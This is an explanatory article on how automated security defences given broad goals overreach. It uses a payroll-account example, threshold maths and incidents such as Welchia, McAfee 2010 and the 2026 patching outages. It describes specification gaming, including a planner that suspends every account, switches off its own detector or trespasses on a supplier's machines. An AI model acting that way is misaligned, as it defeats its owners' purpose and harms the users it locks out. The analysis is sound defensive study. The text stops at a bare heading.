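# How self-protecting computer systems fail when given broad security goals

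## What is a self-protecting system, and what is an abstract security goal?

A self-protecting system is a computer system that detects threats to itself and responds to them while it is running, without waiting for a person. The threat may be an intruder with a stolen password, a worm spreading from machine to machine, or a server fault that is about to overload other servers. Responses range from asking a user to log in again to disconnecting a whole company from the internet.

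Someone has to tell a self-protecting system what to protect and what it may sacrifice to do so. Owners often do this with an abstract security goal, an instruction such as "keep the network secure" that names a desired condition but doesn't specify which actions the system may take or what losses are acceptable. Such goals are attractive because nobody can list every attack in advance, and an attack at three in the morning may be over before an administrator reads the first alert. But if the owner doesn't specify the acceptable actions and losses, they will be determined by the system's designers or its own calculations.

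### IBM's proposal of 2001

The idea of giving a computer system a broad objective and letting it work out the rest can be traced to March 2001, when Paul Horn, IBM's senior vice president of research, proposed "autonomic computing" in a keynote address at Harvard. He took the name from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. IBM's manifesto, *autonomic computing*, published that October, described a practical aim, automating day-to-day operations, which it distinguished from building "thinking machines". In *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, Kephart and Chess (2003) argued that even the best administrators would soon be unable to configure and maintain computer systems, because software had grown to tens of millions of lines and companies were connecting their systems to one another and to the internet.

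Kephart and Chess described autonomic systems as ones that manage themselves "given high-level objectives from administrators". They divided self-management into four aspects: a system would configure itself, optimise its own performance, heal its own faults and protect itself. To protect itself, the system would defend itself as a whole against large, correlated problems caused by malicious attacks or by cascading failures that self-healing had not corrected. It would also use early reports from sensors to anticipate problems and prevent them.

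In a cascading failure, one part breaks down and strains others enough that they break down too. Kephart and Chess included defence against such failures in their definition of self-protection, which made it broader than security in the everyday sense. Under their definition, a defence that keeps every attacker out but brings down service after service has failed at self-protection.

They expected owners to hand over control gradually. Automated functions would first collect information for human administrators, then suggest courses of action. Later, as the technology and people's faith in it improved, the functions would make and carry out lower-level decisions, while people kept the less frequent, higher-level ones.

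Kephart (2005), in *Research Challenges of Autonomic Computing*, described self-protection more concretely, as routine maintenance and active defence. For maintenance, the system continually checks that firewall settings and antivirus updates comply with policy, and blocks or repairs any component that does not comply. For active defence, components that notice suspicious behaviour alert one another and raise the general level of vigilance, at least temporarily. Both tasks already involve the system acting against parts of itself.

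### One suspicious login, followed round the loop

A hypothetical firm has 2,000 staff accounts. Its automatic defence has four response actions, meaning things it can do to the firm's own systems. It can demand a new login, suspend an account, isolate a machine from the rest of the network, or cut the firm's link to the outside world.

A payroll clerk logs in at head office at 5 p.m. Three hours later, someone logs in to the clerk's account from another continent.

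In Kephart and Chess's design, each self-managing component has two parts. The managed element does the ordinary work; here it is the directory that holds the staff accounts. The autonomic manager watches and controls that element through four functions (monitor, analyse, plan and execute), which share a store of knowledge. IBM's lecture slides (2004) specify what each function passes to the next, and the clerk's case shows the sequence.

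1. *Monitor.* This function collects raw events and correlates them. Either login would be unremarkable alone. Together they make what the slides term a symptom, a sign that something else is present.
2. *Analyse.* The symptom goes to the analysis function, which compares it with the knowledge store: the clerk's usual hours, approved travel, the addresses of the firm's own remote-access servers. If no innocent explanation turns up, the function concludes that the firm must get the account out of a stranger's hands, and it passes that requirement on.
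3. *Plan.* The planning function turns the requirement into an ordered set of steps. It might end the account's open sessions, suspend the account and notify the help desk. It might instead demand a new login and wait.
4. *Execute.* This function sends the commands to the directory, which carries them out.

Then the loop starts again, and the monitor collects the effects of the response along with everything else. If the clerk is locked out and tries the old password ten times, the monitor collects ten new events.

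The clerk may have done nothing wrong, because a phone that routes its traffic through a commercial privacy service can appear to be on another continent. In *Security in an autonomic computing environment*, a companion paper from IBM in 2003, Chess, Palmer and White argued that detecting an intrusion "will always be an approximate business". Even the best detector produces false positives (harmless events or users marked as threats), misses real intrusions, or does both.

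Chess and colleagues also explained why the methods engineers use for unreliable hardware only partly apply to security. Engineers usually assume that faults occur independently, so two at once are much rarer than one. An intruder can deliberately compromise several parts of a system together and will try to hide the intrusion. The intruder also always has a head start, because an intrusion comes before its detection. In their view, a system can at best shorten that interval. This pushes designers to make the system act early, on less evidence, which means it suspends more clerks by mistake.

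### Three things to protect, and a conflict among them

Security engineers commonly divide what a defence protects into confidentiality, integrity and availability. Yuan and Malek used this division in *A Taxonomy and Survey of Self-Protecting Software Systems* (2012) to classify research on self-protection. Confidentiality is protection against unauthorised access and impersonation. The firm loses it if a stranger reads the salaries in the payroll file. Integrity is protection against tampering and hijacking. The firm loses it if the stranger redirects the salaries to another bank account. Availability is protection against the degradation or denial of service. The firm loses it if the clerk cannot open the file on payday, whether an attacker or the defence caused the problem.

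Most strong response actions give up some availability to gain confidentiality and integrity. Suspending an account, for example, prevents anyone from using it to leak or alter data, but also prevents its owner from working. Yuan and Malek found the same trade-off in the research projects they examined, which tended to pursue integrity with either confidentiality or availability, but not all three. A typical response to a network intrusion was to change the network settings to disconnect the affected machine, which preserved confidentiality and integrity but reduced availability. Separate research on systems that keep running while under attack specialized in availability and borrowed its methods from fault tolerance.

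Responses to an attack differ greatly in how much they reduce availability. Yuan and Malek describe an intruder who is copying customer data out of an online bank and suddenly loses access. A router may have dropped the connection from the intruder's address, or the firewall may have closed it because the transfer was too large. A monitor may have shut down one misbehaving copy of the application, or shut down the server and sent all requests to a backup. The bank's access rules may have disabled the user account. The intruder sees the same result in every case, but the effect on other customers depends on which response the system used and, if it shut down the server, on whether the backup worked.

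### Rules, goals and utility functions

The system chooses among such measures according to its policy, which is the instruction, in whatever form, that the owner has given it. Jeffrey Kephart and William Walsh, both at IBM, sorted policies in 2004 into action rules, goals and utility functions. Walsh, Tesauro and colleagues compared the three in the same year in *Utility Functions in Autonomic Systems*. They were writing about sharing servers in a data centre, but the distinction applies fairly easily to security. Here is one instruction about the firm's accounts, written as each of the three types.

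An *action rule* states what to do in a given situation: "If one account logs in from two continents within four hours, suspend it." The machine has almost no discretion because it only checks the condition and acts. The rule's author must know the low-level workings of the system intimately, as Walsh and colleagues noted. Even a simple rule tends to need exceptions. "Update the operating system every four months," for example, doesn't cover what to do when the update threatens to break other software or the machine is too busy to take down. Kephart reported that IBM researchers who observed system administrators at work came to expect policy-writing to be far more iterative than many had imagined.

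A *goal* states the condition to reach and leaves the choice of actions to the system. An example is "No one but its owner shall be able to use a staff account." A goal only sorts the system's possible states into desirable and undesirable ones, so any feasible action that leads to a desirable state will do. Walsh and colleagues pointed out that a goal gives the system no reason to improve on the first acceptable state it finds. Suspending the clerk's account would satisfy the example goal. So would cutting the outside link, at least against an intruder on another continent, and the goal doesn't rank either action above the other.

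A *utility function* rates each possible state with a number, and the system looks for the feasible state with the highest number. Walsh and colleagues usually expected the number to be an amount of money. The firm might write: "Count a loss of $50,000 for each intruder who gets free use of an account, and $50 for each hour in which an employee cannot work. Keep the expected loss as small as possible." The system now has wide discretion over how to do this, but the owner has set the dollar value of each harm.

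To use those prices the machine also needs a model of what each action achieves. Let *p* be the probability that the evening login is an intruder, *d* the cost of the disruption an action causes, and *s* the share of intruders it stops. Then

expected loss = *d* + *p* × (1 − *s*) × $50,000.

The figures in the table are invented, but they show how the choice comes out.

| Response | Disruption (*d*) | Intruders stopped (*s*) | Expected loss if *p* = 30% | Expected loss if *p* = 1% |
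|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0 | 0% | $15,000 | $500 |
| Demand a new login | $5 | 80% | $3,005 | $105 |
| Suspend the account | $400 | 98% | $700 | $410 |
| Isolate the clerk's office machine | $800 | 10% | $14,300 | $1,250 |
| Cut the outside link for an hour | $100,000 | 100% | $100,000 | $100,000 |

Suspension is the best response when the evidence is strong, and a new login is best when the probability of an intrusion is below about 4.4 per cent. Isolating the office machine does little in either case, because the thief is probably using another one. Cutting the link is the worst choice by a wide margin, even though it stops every intruder, because 2,000 people lose an hour each. A planner working from the goal alone would ignore the disruption column. On a strict reading, cutting the link even satisfies the goal best, because every other response lets some intruders through.

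The prices come from the owner, while *p*, *s* and the estimated length of each disruption come from the model, and an error in either can make the result wrong. The prices alone are hard to set. Kephart, an advocate of utility functions, conceded that people find them "difficult and awkward to specify". *The Utility of Utility* (Kephart, 2011) gives an example from data-centre cooling. Suppose an administrator wants to save energy while keeping every temperature sensor below a limit, and writes a function that drops to zero as soon as any sensor exceeds it. The function then gives the same score to a room with one hot sensor and a room with ten, although most administrators would much prefer the first. The remedy was to replace the sudden drop with a gradual one, so that the score falls as more sensors overheat.

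An abstract security goal such as "keep the network secure" is less precise than any of these three forms. A goal in Kephart and Walsh's sense includes a test that separates acceptable states from unacceptable ones, but an abstract security goal often doesn't. "Keep the network secure" doesn't specify whether a network with one suspected intruder and 2,000 working employees counts as secure, and someone must supply that test before a machine can act on the instruction. Chess and colleagues observed that people set some policies only implicitly, by accepting a default, as a firm probably does when it buys a defence and switches it on. The default may not match what the firm cares about. Kephart mentioned self-tuning databases that were built to process as many queries as possible, regardless of type, although some queries mattered far more than others to the businesses using them.

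### From antivirus to agents that act on plain language

In the 1990s, before the term "autonomic computing" was in use, IBM researchers including Kephart, Chess and White developed an automated defence against viruses, which they called an immune system for computers. A machine that found a suspected virus sent a sample to a central laboratory. Software there let the virus reproduce in isolation, extracted a recognisable pattern from the copies, and sent detection and repair instructions back to customers' machines. The system needed little human help, and it had little room to do more than intended because its response was to find and clean infected files.

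The wider programme set off a decade of research on systems that could do more. *A Systematic Survey of Self-Protecting Software Systems* (Yuan, Esfahani and Malek, 2014) is the main overview of that work. It grew out of a 2012 survey by Yuan and Malek, which graded about thirty projects on a scale modelled on the control loop. Research was abundant at the lowest level, monitoring and detection. Other projects also analysed the nature of an attack. Work was noticeably scarcer at the top level, where a system plans its own countermeasures. Yuan and Malek described their sample as representative rather than exhaustive, and it covered research projects, so it is weak evidence about commercial products. The imbalance still matters here, because planning determines whether the payroll clerk is asked to log in again or has their account suspended.

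Few of the systems in the same survey left decisions solely to an algorithm, and those few dealt with narrow problems such as spotting anomalies. Most relied on rules and policies that people had written, and some turned to a person as a last resort. Yuan and Malek suggested that this was because an algorithm needs a quantity to improve, and nobody had a good way to measure the overall security of a complex system.

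Reinforcement learning avoids the need to write rules, but it doesn't supply the missing measure of how well a system meets its goal. A learning agent tries actions, receives a score from a reward function, and learns to favour the actions that score well. Kephart described an early use of this method by Michael Littman and colleagues to repair networks. They injected many types of fault into a network during training and let the algorithm explore different tests and repairs. It learned which repairs earned the most reward without diagnosing the faults. Kephart questioned whether the method would scale to larger systems, and he warned that a working system can tolerate little trial and error. Researchers therefore now train defensive agents mostly in cyber gyms, which are simulated networks with simulated attackers. The reward function replaces the utility function, and whoever writes it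 must still decide how much weight to give each outcome.

By 2026 security companies were also selling agents built on language models to contain identity threats, which are attacks that use stolen or misused accounts. Such an agent can read login records, investigate an account's recent activity and act against the account. It can also take instructions in ordinary language. Kephart and Chess wanted policies that "specify what is desired, not how it is to be accomplished", and assumed programmers would need special tools to translate those policies into lower-level actions. An administrator at the firm can now type "contain any compromised account" and let the agent choose whether to force a new login or cut an outside link.

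## Why does a broad security goal lead to overreach?

The most direct way to make "contain any compromised account" precise is to have the defence minimise the number of compromised accounts in use. For the firm with 2,000 staff accounts, the best plan under this goal is to suspend them all, which leaves none in use, even though the goal sounds like what the owner asked for.

### How suspending everyone becomes the best plan

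For each account, the defence has only an estimated probability *p* that a stranger controls it. After the odd evening login, the payroll clerk's account might have a *p* of 30 per cent, while the account of a colleague who has done nothing unusual has a *p* of 0.001 per cent. The expected number of compromised accounts in use is the sum of these probabilities over every account that is still open:

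expected number = *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*₂₀₀₀

Suspending an account removes its term from the sum. Every term is greater than zero, because no detector can rule out an intrusion completely, so every suspension lowers the total. The goal adds nothing to the total for suspending an account. A planner that begins with the clerk gets the largest reduction first, but each further suspension still lowers the total, so it continues through the last account. The expected number is then exactly zero, which no other plan achieves.

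Better detection would not change this result, because even if it cut the colleague's *p* to a hundredth of its value, suspending the account would still lower the total slightly. A better planner would make the problem worse. A crude planner that considers only accounts with a recent alert would suspend a few people and appear sensible, but one that compares every combination of actions would find the shutdown. An owner can therefore run a defence with a badly flawed goal for years and discover the flaw only after upgrading the planner or giving it more response actions.

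### The letter of the goal and its purpose

AI researchers call this kind of failure specification gaming, in which an agent satisfies its goal as stated but defeats the goal's purpose. In a well-known example from 2016, OpenAI trained an agent to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the course. The researchers rewarded the agent for points, assuming that this would teach it to finish the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and outscored human players without finishing the course.

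The firm's planner games its goal without any cunning, only by adding up the probabilities that accounts are compromised. Some actions that lower the count of compromised accounts help the firm, and others don't. Suspending a hijacked account does both, but suspending an innocent one lowers the count only slightly and keeps someone from working for a day.

If the defence counts only accounts that its own detector has flagged, it can also bring the count to zero by switching off the detector, which leaves every account open to thieves. The same instruction can therefore lead to a total lockout or to no defence, depending on which quantity the designer specified and which actions the planner can take.

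A defence built on a language model would probably avoid both extremes, since it has learned from ordinary text that companies need their employees to be able to work. But the agent would still have to decide how much suspicion justifies a suspension, and general knowledge about companies doesn't include how much a stolen account or an employee's idle hour would harm this particular company. Any consistent way of deciding amounts to choosing a threshold for *p*.

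### What changes when a lockout has a price

One repair is to charge the defence for every legitimate user it locks out. Let *c* be the cost of suspending a legitimate user and *L* the loss from leaving a compromised account open. Assume that a suspension stops an intruder completely, and that it costs the firm nothing extra if a stranger already controls the account. The expected losses for one account are then:

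- leave it open: *p* × *L*
- suspend it: (1 − *p*) × *c*

Suspension is cheaper when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*c*. Adding *pc* to both sides gives *p*(*c* + *L*) > *c*, so the defence should suspend the account when

*p* > *c* / (*c* + *L*).

With *c* = $100 and *L* = $10,000, the threshold is 100/10,100, or about 1 per cent. The clerk's account is far above it and the colleague's far below. The original goal turns out to be the special case in which *c* is zero: the threshold is then zero as well, and every account exceeds it. (If a suspension costs the firm *c* even when a stranger controls the account, because the rightful owner can't work either, the threshold becomes *c*/*L*. That is nearly the same number as long as *L* is much larger than *c*.)

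Suppose the designer overestimates *L* a hundredfold and enters $1 million. The threshold falls to about 0.01 per cent. How much harm this does depends on how many accounts lie between the two thresholds. In an invented example of an ordinary day at the firm, 1,900 accounts have a *p* of 0.001 per cent, 90 have a *p* of 0.1 per cent because their owners are travelling or have new phones, and 10 look distinctly odd and have a *p* of 3 per cent. The table shows the expected cost of four policies when the true value of *L* is $10,000.

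| Policy | Accounts suspended | Loss from intruders | Cost of lockouts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave every account open | 0 | $4,090 | $0 | $4,090 |
| Threshold with the correct *L* | 10 | $1,090 | $970 | $2,060 |
| Threshold with *L* a hundred times too high | 100 | $190 | $9,961 | $10,151 |
| No price on lockouts | 2,000 | $0 | $199,959 | $199,959 |

The defence halves the firm's expected losses when its figures are correct. With the inflated *L*, it costs the firm more than twice as much as having no defence, and nearly all of the 100 people it locks out are innocent. The defence's own calculations would not reveal the problem, because at $1 million per stolen account, suspending the 90 travellers appears to avoid $90,000 of expected loss at a cost of about $9,000.

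Only the ratio of *L* to *c* affects the threshold, so underestimating *c* a hundredfold has the same effect as overestimating *L* a hundredfold. A designer can easily inflate *L* by entering the worst breach imaginable instead of the average one, which the formula requires. A firm can easily underestimate *c* because the hours lost to lockouts are scattered across every department and may never be added up. Even if *L* and *c* were correct, a detector that overstated *p* tenfold would give the 90 travellers a *p* of 1 per cent, just over the correct threshold, and the defence would suspend them.

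### Missing costs, wrong weights and unseen effects

Adding a service cost therefore replaces one source of overreach with another. When the goal omits a cost altogether, the result can be as extreme as suspending everyone, which at least makes the fault easy to notice. Adding the missing term helps, but only for the cost it covers. The $100 covers an employee's lost time but not the business lost when a customer gives up waiting for that employee and goes to a competitor.

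A wrong weight in the goal is harder to notice. A defence that suspends 100 people looks much like one that suspends 10, because each suspension has the same stated reason and a suspicious login to support it. To find the error, the owner would have to compare the weights with the harm that thefts and lockouts have caused. That takes records of both, and serious thefts may be too rare to give a reliable average.

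Correct penalties don't prevent harm if the system cannot predict that an action will cause it. Suppose the firm's goal includes a heavy penalty for every employee who is paid late. The payroll software has its own account, and one month it logs in from a new server, which looks suspicious. If the defence's knowledge store has no record linking that account to salaries, the planner predicts no late payments. It counts only the usual $100 penalty for suspending an account, suspends it, and 2,000 people go unpaid.

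Some effects appear only when many actions happen at once. If an idle hour costs $50, setting *c* to $100 means assuming that a suspended employee gets back to work in two hours. A help desk that can restore 20 accounts an hour can do this for a few people. But if the defence suspends 100 accounts at once, the last person waits five hours, which costs $250, and the wait is even longer if the help desk's own accounts are suspended. A planner that evaluates each account separately doesn't account for this delay, because it uses the same $100 for every suspension.

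### Acting on machines that belong to someone else

A response can also be overreach when it does more good than harm, if the owner had no right to order it. Suppose an attack on the firm comes from infected computers at a supplier. Breaking into those computers and removing the infection might be the easiest response for the firm, and might even help the supplier, but it would still be an intrusion, and in many countries a crime. The firm also doesn't know what the supplier's machines do or who depends on them, so unseen side effects are especially likely. Giving the planner a penalty for trespassing doesn't solve the problem, because it would still trespass whenever the expected benefit was larger than the penalty.

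The Welchia worm of 2003 made repairs of this kind on a huge scale. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. An earlier worm, Blaster, had spread that August through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched in July. Welchia appeared about a week later and entered machines through the same flaw, without permission. UC Davis' *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm*, a notice to the university's computer users, describes how Welchia then tried to remove Blaster and apply Microsoft's patch. It would reportedly delete itself on 1 January 2004.

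On a single machine, Welchia might seem helpful, although it also caused random restarts and did not always manage to install the patch. It did more harm to networks. To find more machines, the worm sent out echo requests, or "pings", short messages to which a working computer replies. One ping is trivial, but a great many copies were sending them at once. Pearson (2003), in *Urgent*, an alert to university security staff on 19 August, passed on reports of serious network degradation. Some universities had temporarily blocked the whole class of traffic that includes pings.

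The security company Symantec (2003) raised its threat rating for Welchia from level two to level four the next day, after reports that some users at large enterprises could not reach critical network resources. The worm appeared to have been written to clean up after Blaster, but Patrick Evans, a regional manager at Symantec, said that "despite its original intent" it was preventing administrators from doing so.

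Welchia also disrupted US government networks. According to Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003), web services nearly stopped on 50,000 computers of the Navy-Marine Corps Intranet. In Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003), Captain Chris Christopher, a network official, called Welchia "an unintentional denial-of-service attack". Such an attack floods a system with so much traffic that it becomes unusable. Welchia caused the first serious shutdown in the network's short history. Nextgov's *In need of a quick fix* (2003) reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs had coped with Blaster but could not control the traffic from Welchia. GAO, Congress's audit office, confirmed in September 2003 testimony that both worms had affected federal agencies.

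Welchia is good evidence that a repair which helps one machine can cripple a network when thousands of machines carry it out together. This is a narrower point than how self-protecting systems fail, because Welchia was not one. It had no legitimate owner, nobody had given it a security goal, and observers inferred its author's intentions from its behaviour. It also took the decision about when to patch away from the people responsible. The Navy had held back Microsoft's patch for testing. Christopher told Route Fifty that they were "erring on the side of caution" and that caution is usually rewarded but sometimes penalized. The Navy was preparing to install the patch when the worm arrived.

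### The patching outages of November 2026

By 2026 a month of testing was hard to justify, because AI models were finding software flaws much faster than people had, and organisations had to assume that attackers were using similar models. Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to *Wall Street Journal* figures cited in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). In Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026), Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of the security company A Security, said emergency patches were going into core infrastructure within hours, often without a full test cycle.

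Applying many fixes makes a failure likely, even if each fix is quite safe. Suppose each fix independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something important. With 170 fixes, the probability of at least one breakage is 1 − 0.999¹⁷⁰, or about 16 per cent. With 1,400, it is about 75 per cent. These percentages only illustrate the effect, because real patches bundle many fixes together and no organisation runs all of Microsoft's products.

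Several large US organisations had outages in mid-November. On the 16th, JPMorgan Chase customers could not log in or move money for much of the day, and customers of other banks, including Wells Fargo and Bank of America, also reported trouble. On the 17th, news broke that the classified internal network of the National Security Agency (NSA) was down. *Banks, Flights, Spy Networks* (Gatz, 2026) quotes at length a statement issued that day by Senator Mark Warner, vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee. Warner argued that because AI finds vulnerabilities so quickly, companies and agencies were under pressure to patch them immediately, "often all at once", on systems that were not built for that pace. He said the evidence so far pointed to "legitimate efforts to secure our systems, not malicious activity", but called this assessment preliminary.

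The link to patching is better supported for the NSA than for the banks. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems, including at the NSA, did "not come back up" as expected after patches for flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the agency said only that the network went offline during "scheduled routine maintenance". The two accounts are compatible, since administrators often install patches during scheduled maintenance.

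JPMorgan blamed a software bug and did not mention a patch. The link between the bank outages and patching rests on two reports. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Warner's office attributed the "banking outages" to botched patches. Three unnamed people told the *Washington Sun* that bank executives and the NSA had blamed rushed fixes in private talks with members of Congress. Nobody has established whether the other banks had faults of their own or felt the effects of JPMorgan's. Clayton told a House committee that there was no indication the outages were related. That doesn't rule out a shared pressure to patch quickly, because rushed patches can cause different faults at different organisations.

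In these accounts, people approved and applied the patches, so the outages are not a proven case of an autonomous agent overreaching. Bank of America had 3,000 of its own staff and 1,000 hired contractors fixing flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Still, the outages suggest that a broad mandate to close every gap quickly can push people towards the same error as a planner with an inflated *L*. Jeff Collins, head of the technology company WanAware, told Forlini that anxiety over "the theoretical risk of a breach" was driving a rush to eliminate vulnerabilities.

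Amit Shah, who founded the AI company InstaLILY, considers the outages "a failure of implementation". An AI tool can find a vulnerability in seconds without any information about what else the fix will break. The person who approves the patch, Shah said, "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". That person is in the same position as the planner in the payroll-account example. Shah's view implies that the organisations could have avoided the outages and kept most of the security benefit if whoever approved each fix had known which systems depended on the part it changed.

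Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American non-profit, disagrees. Steinhauer accepts that overstretched staff install fixes they have not fully tested, and that some of these break things, but thinks organisations must go through this phase while they repair their software. Similarly, a transport department that finds a crack in a bridge must stop traffic to mend it, because a collapse would be worse than the disruption. Steinhauer hopes the number of newly found flaws will peak and then fall as the underlying faults disappear.

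The bridge comparison supports quick repair better than it supports untested repair. A transport department that closes a bridge on purpose can warn drivers and send them another way, but JPMorgan's customers had no such warning. Waiting is also risky, as the Navy found in 2003, and the risk has probably grown. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report on attackers who use language models to work backwards from a published patch to the flaw it closes. Each day an organisation spends testing a published patch before installing it gives these attackers another day to exploit the flaw there.

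The threshold formula helps locate the disagreement. In it, *p* is the chance that someone exploits the flaw before testing ends, *L* is the damage this would do, and *c* is the expected cost of an outage from installing the patch untested. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck told Reuters that 100,000 vulnerabilities became public in 2026 and that 1,363 of them, or about 1.4 per cent, were known to have been exploited. The chance that a typical flaw is exploited at one particular organisation during a few days of testing must be much lower. For a flaw in widely used software that faces the internet, it could be far higher. This difference favours Shah's reading for most patches and Steinhauer's for the most dangerous few, but a mandate to patch everything at once applies equally to both. The final incident reports on the November outages had not appeared when Gatz wrote on 18 November,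 so it was still unclear which kind of patch was involved and whether a short test would have caught the fault.

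## Why do automatic defences lock out legitimate users?

A defence can correctly weigh the harm of thefts against the harm of lockouts and still lock out ten legitimate users for every intruder it stops, because intruders are rare. When a detector checks thousands of legitimate users, even a small error rate can produce more false positives than there are intruders.

### Twenty-two flagged accounts

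Suppose strangers control 2 of the firm's 2,000 staff accounts. A detector checks every account once a day. It catches 99 per cent of the compromised accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the others, so on an average day it flags

- 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 compromised accounts, and
- 1,998 × 0.01 = 19.98 legitimate ones.

That makes about 22 flagged accounts, 20 of which belong to legitimate users. The probability that a flagged account is compromised is 1.98/21.96, or about 9 per cent.

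People who hear that a detector is right 99 per cent of the time tend to expect about 99 per cent of its alarms to be correct. This is the base-rate fallacy, which overlooks how common something is before anyone tests for it (the base rate, here 1 account in 1,000). *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical example. A patient tests positive for a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000, and the test is 99 per cent accurate for both sick and healthy people. The patient's chance of having the disease is still only about 1 per cent, because there are so many healthy people that false positives far outnumber true ones.

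Axelsson then imagined a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users. A detector examines the 100,000 events its machines produce each day, two of which are intrusions. If the detector never misses an intrusion and wrongly flags one harmless event in 100,000, it raises one false alarm a day, and about two thirds of its alarms are real. If it wrongly flags one in 1,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day, and only 2 per cent of its alarms are real. The share of intrusions it catches matters much less. At the lower false alarm rate, a detector that catches 70 per cent of intrusions instead of all of them still has 58 per cent real alarms, down from 66 per cent.

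The detectors that Axelsson reviewed were of two types. Signature detectors look for known attack patterns, and a few came close to the target of one false alarm in 100,000 events. Anomaly detectors flag whatever is unusual for a user or machine, and all of those reviewed missed the target by a factor of ten or more. The exact target doesn't apply to a modern network, because these systems date from the 1990s and the figure of two intrusions a day was an assumption. But according to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the fallacy "remains in effect", and the field still doesn't clearly understand how low a false-alarm rate has to be.

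Axelsson worried mainly that the person reading the alarms would soon learn to ignore them. An automatic defence instead responds to the hundredth false alarm of the day exactly as it did to the first, so the harm falls on users, who lose their access.

### When the lockout is the right decision

If locking out an innocent user costs $100 and a stolen account costs $10,000, suspension is worthwhile when the probability of theft exceeds *c*/(*c* + *L*), or about 1 per cent. Each flagged account has a 9 per cent chance of being stolen, so if suspension is the only response available, the defence should suspend all 22, even though 20 belong to innocent employees. Doing so costs about $2,000 in lockouts and prevents about $20,000 in thefts.

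A better detector that wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent of legitimate accounts would lock out two legitimate users instead of 20. But if the detector wrongly flagged 10 per cent, it would flag about 200 legitimate accounts along with the two compromised ones. The probability that any given flagged account was compromised would then fall just below the threshold, so the correct policy would be to ignore the alarms and lock out no one.

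The base rate can also change overnight. Say the firm recovers its two stolen accounts on Monday, and after that thieves take over one account every ten days. The detector still flags 20 legitimate accounts a day, so a flagged account now has only a 0.5 per cent chance of being compromised. A defence that kept locking every flagged account because that was the right decision on Monday would spend $20,000 on lockouts over ten days to prevent one $10,000 theft.

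Monday's lockout and Tuesday's look the same to the employee, but they need different repairs. On Monday the calculation was right, so the firm can reduce the harm only with better evidence, a milder response or a quicker way back in. On Tuesday someone has to find the outdated number and correct it. The share of innocent people among those suspended won't reveal the error by itself, because even the correct policy is expected to suspend 20 innocent people and two thieves on a normal day. The owner has to compare results with that prediction. Twenty innocent people a day and no thief all week suggests that the base rate has fallen, while 200 innocent people in one morning suggests a fault in the detector or an attacker provoking lockouts on purpose.

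### McAfee, April 2010

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee released a new definition file, the list of virus patterns that its scanner looks for. According to Microsoft's *McAfee false positive detection of w32/wecorl.a when using 5958 DAT file* (2010), the scanner then mistook svchost.exe for a virus and quarantined it. Windows uses svchost.exe to run many of its background services, and without it computers shut down and some crashed. The fault seemed to affect only computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3.

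In a statement that day, reprinted in Tom's Hardware's *McAfee Update is Shutting Down Windows XP PCs*, McAfee blamed "incorrect malware alerts" and referred to "moderate to significant performance issues". This understated what customers were seeing. Krebs on Security (2010), a security news site, quoted a description of machines that restarted repeatedly or lost their network connection. McAfee's phrase "a number of customers" leaves the scale vague. By early afternoon on the US East Coast, one thread on the company's support forum had more than 27,000 views, though views are a poor guide to the number of broken computers.

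Adjusting the threshold would not have prevented this mistaken lockout. On the affected version of Windows, the false-positive rate for one essential file had jumped from almost nothing to nearly 100 per cent, so an alarm about that file was almost no evidence of infection. The pattern of alarms was more informative, because a real virus takes time to spread and misses many machines, while this one seemed to appear wherever the new definition file arrived. A defence that paused when many machines reported the same infection in the same hour might have limited the damage.

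Companies used McAfee's central management software to send definition files to all their computers, and DShield's *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* reported that it appeared to have spread the bad file faster. The software could not undo the damage, because the affected machines had dropped off the network. McAfee withdrew the file and issued a second one that suppressed the false detection, along with a tool for restoring svchost.exe. It warned people who saw the alert not to restart the computer before completing the repair (ABC11, *McAfee issues manual fix*, 2010). If a machine had already lost its connection, someone had to repair it in person.

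### Microsoft Entra, April 2025

Organisations use Microsoft's Entra ID service to manage staff accounts and check logins. Over the weekend of 19 April 2025, many of them found that it had marked employees' passwords as leaked and that those employees could no longer log in.

Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Account Blocked by MACE Credential Revocation* (2025) and Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* (2025) both quote the notice in which Microsoft explained the lockouts to customers. When someone logs in, the service issues a token, a digital pass that keeps the person signed in. Microsoft normally records only basic facts about these tokens. On 18 April it discovered that, for "a small percentage of users", it had been recording some of the tokens themselves, which a thief could have used. It fixed the recording and cancelled the tokens.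 Petri also reports that Microsoft traced the lockouts to a new application called MACE Credential Revocation, which had installed itself in customers' systems just before the warnings began. The two explanations are consistent if this application cancelled the tokens.

Blocking every account with a leaked-password warning is a sensible policy, but organisations that did so that weekend were acting on false warnings. Microsoft was taking a precaution to clean up after its own mistake, and the clean-up set off the same warnings as a theft. To prevent a repeat, Microsoft would have to label such maintenance so that the detector doesn't count it as evidence of an attack.

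Customers meanwhile had to work out for themselves whether thieves had their passwords. The Office 365 for IT Pros article, whose author's own organisation was affected, reports finding nothing about the problem on Microsoft's service health page. Some administrators suspected false positives because the flagged accounts should not have been open to ordinary password breaches. Customers' administrators also had to spend part of a holiday weekend restoring the accounts. Like McAfee's scanner, Microsoft's software seems to have carried out a fixed procedure, so neither incident is evidence about agents that choose their own responses.

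### The people who get locked out most

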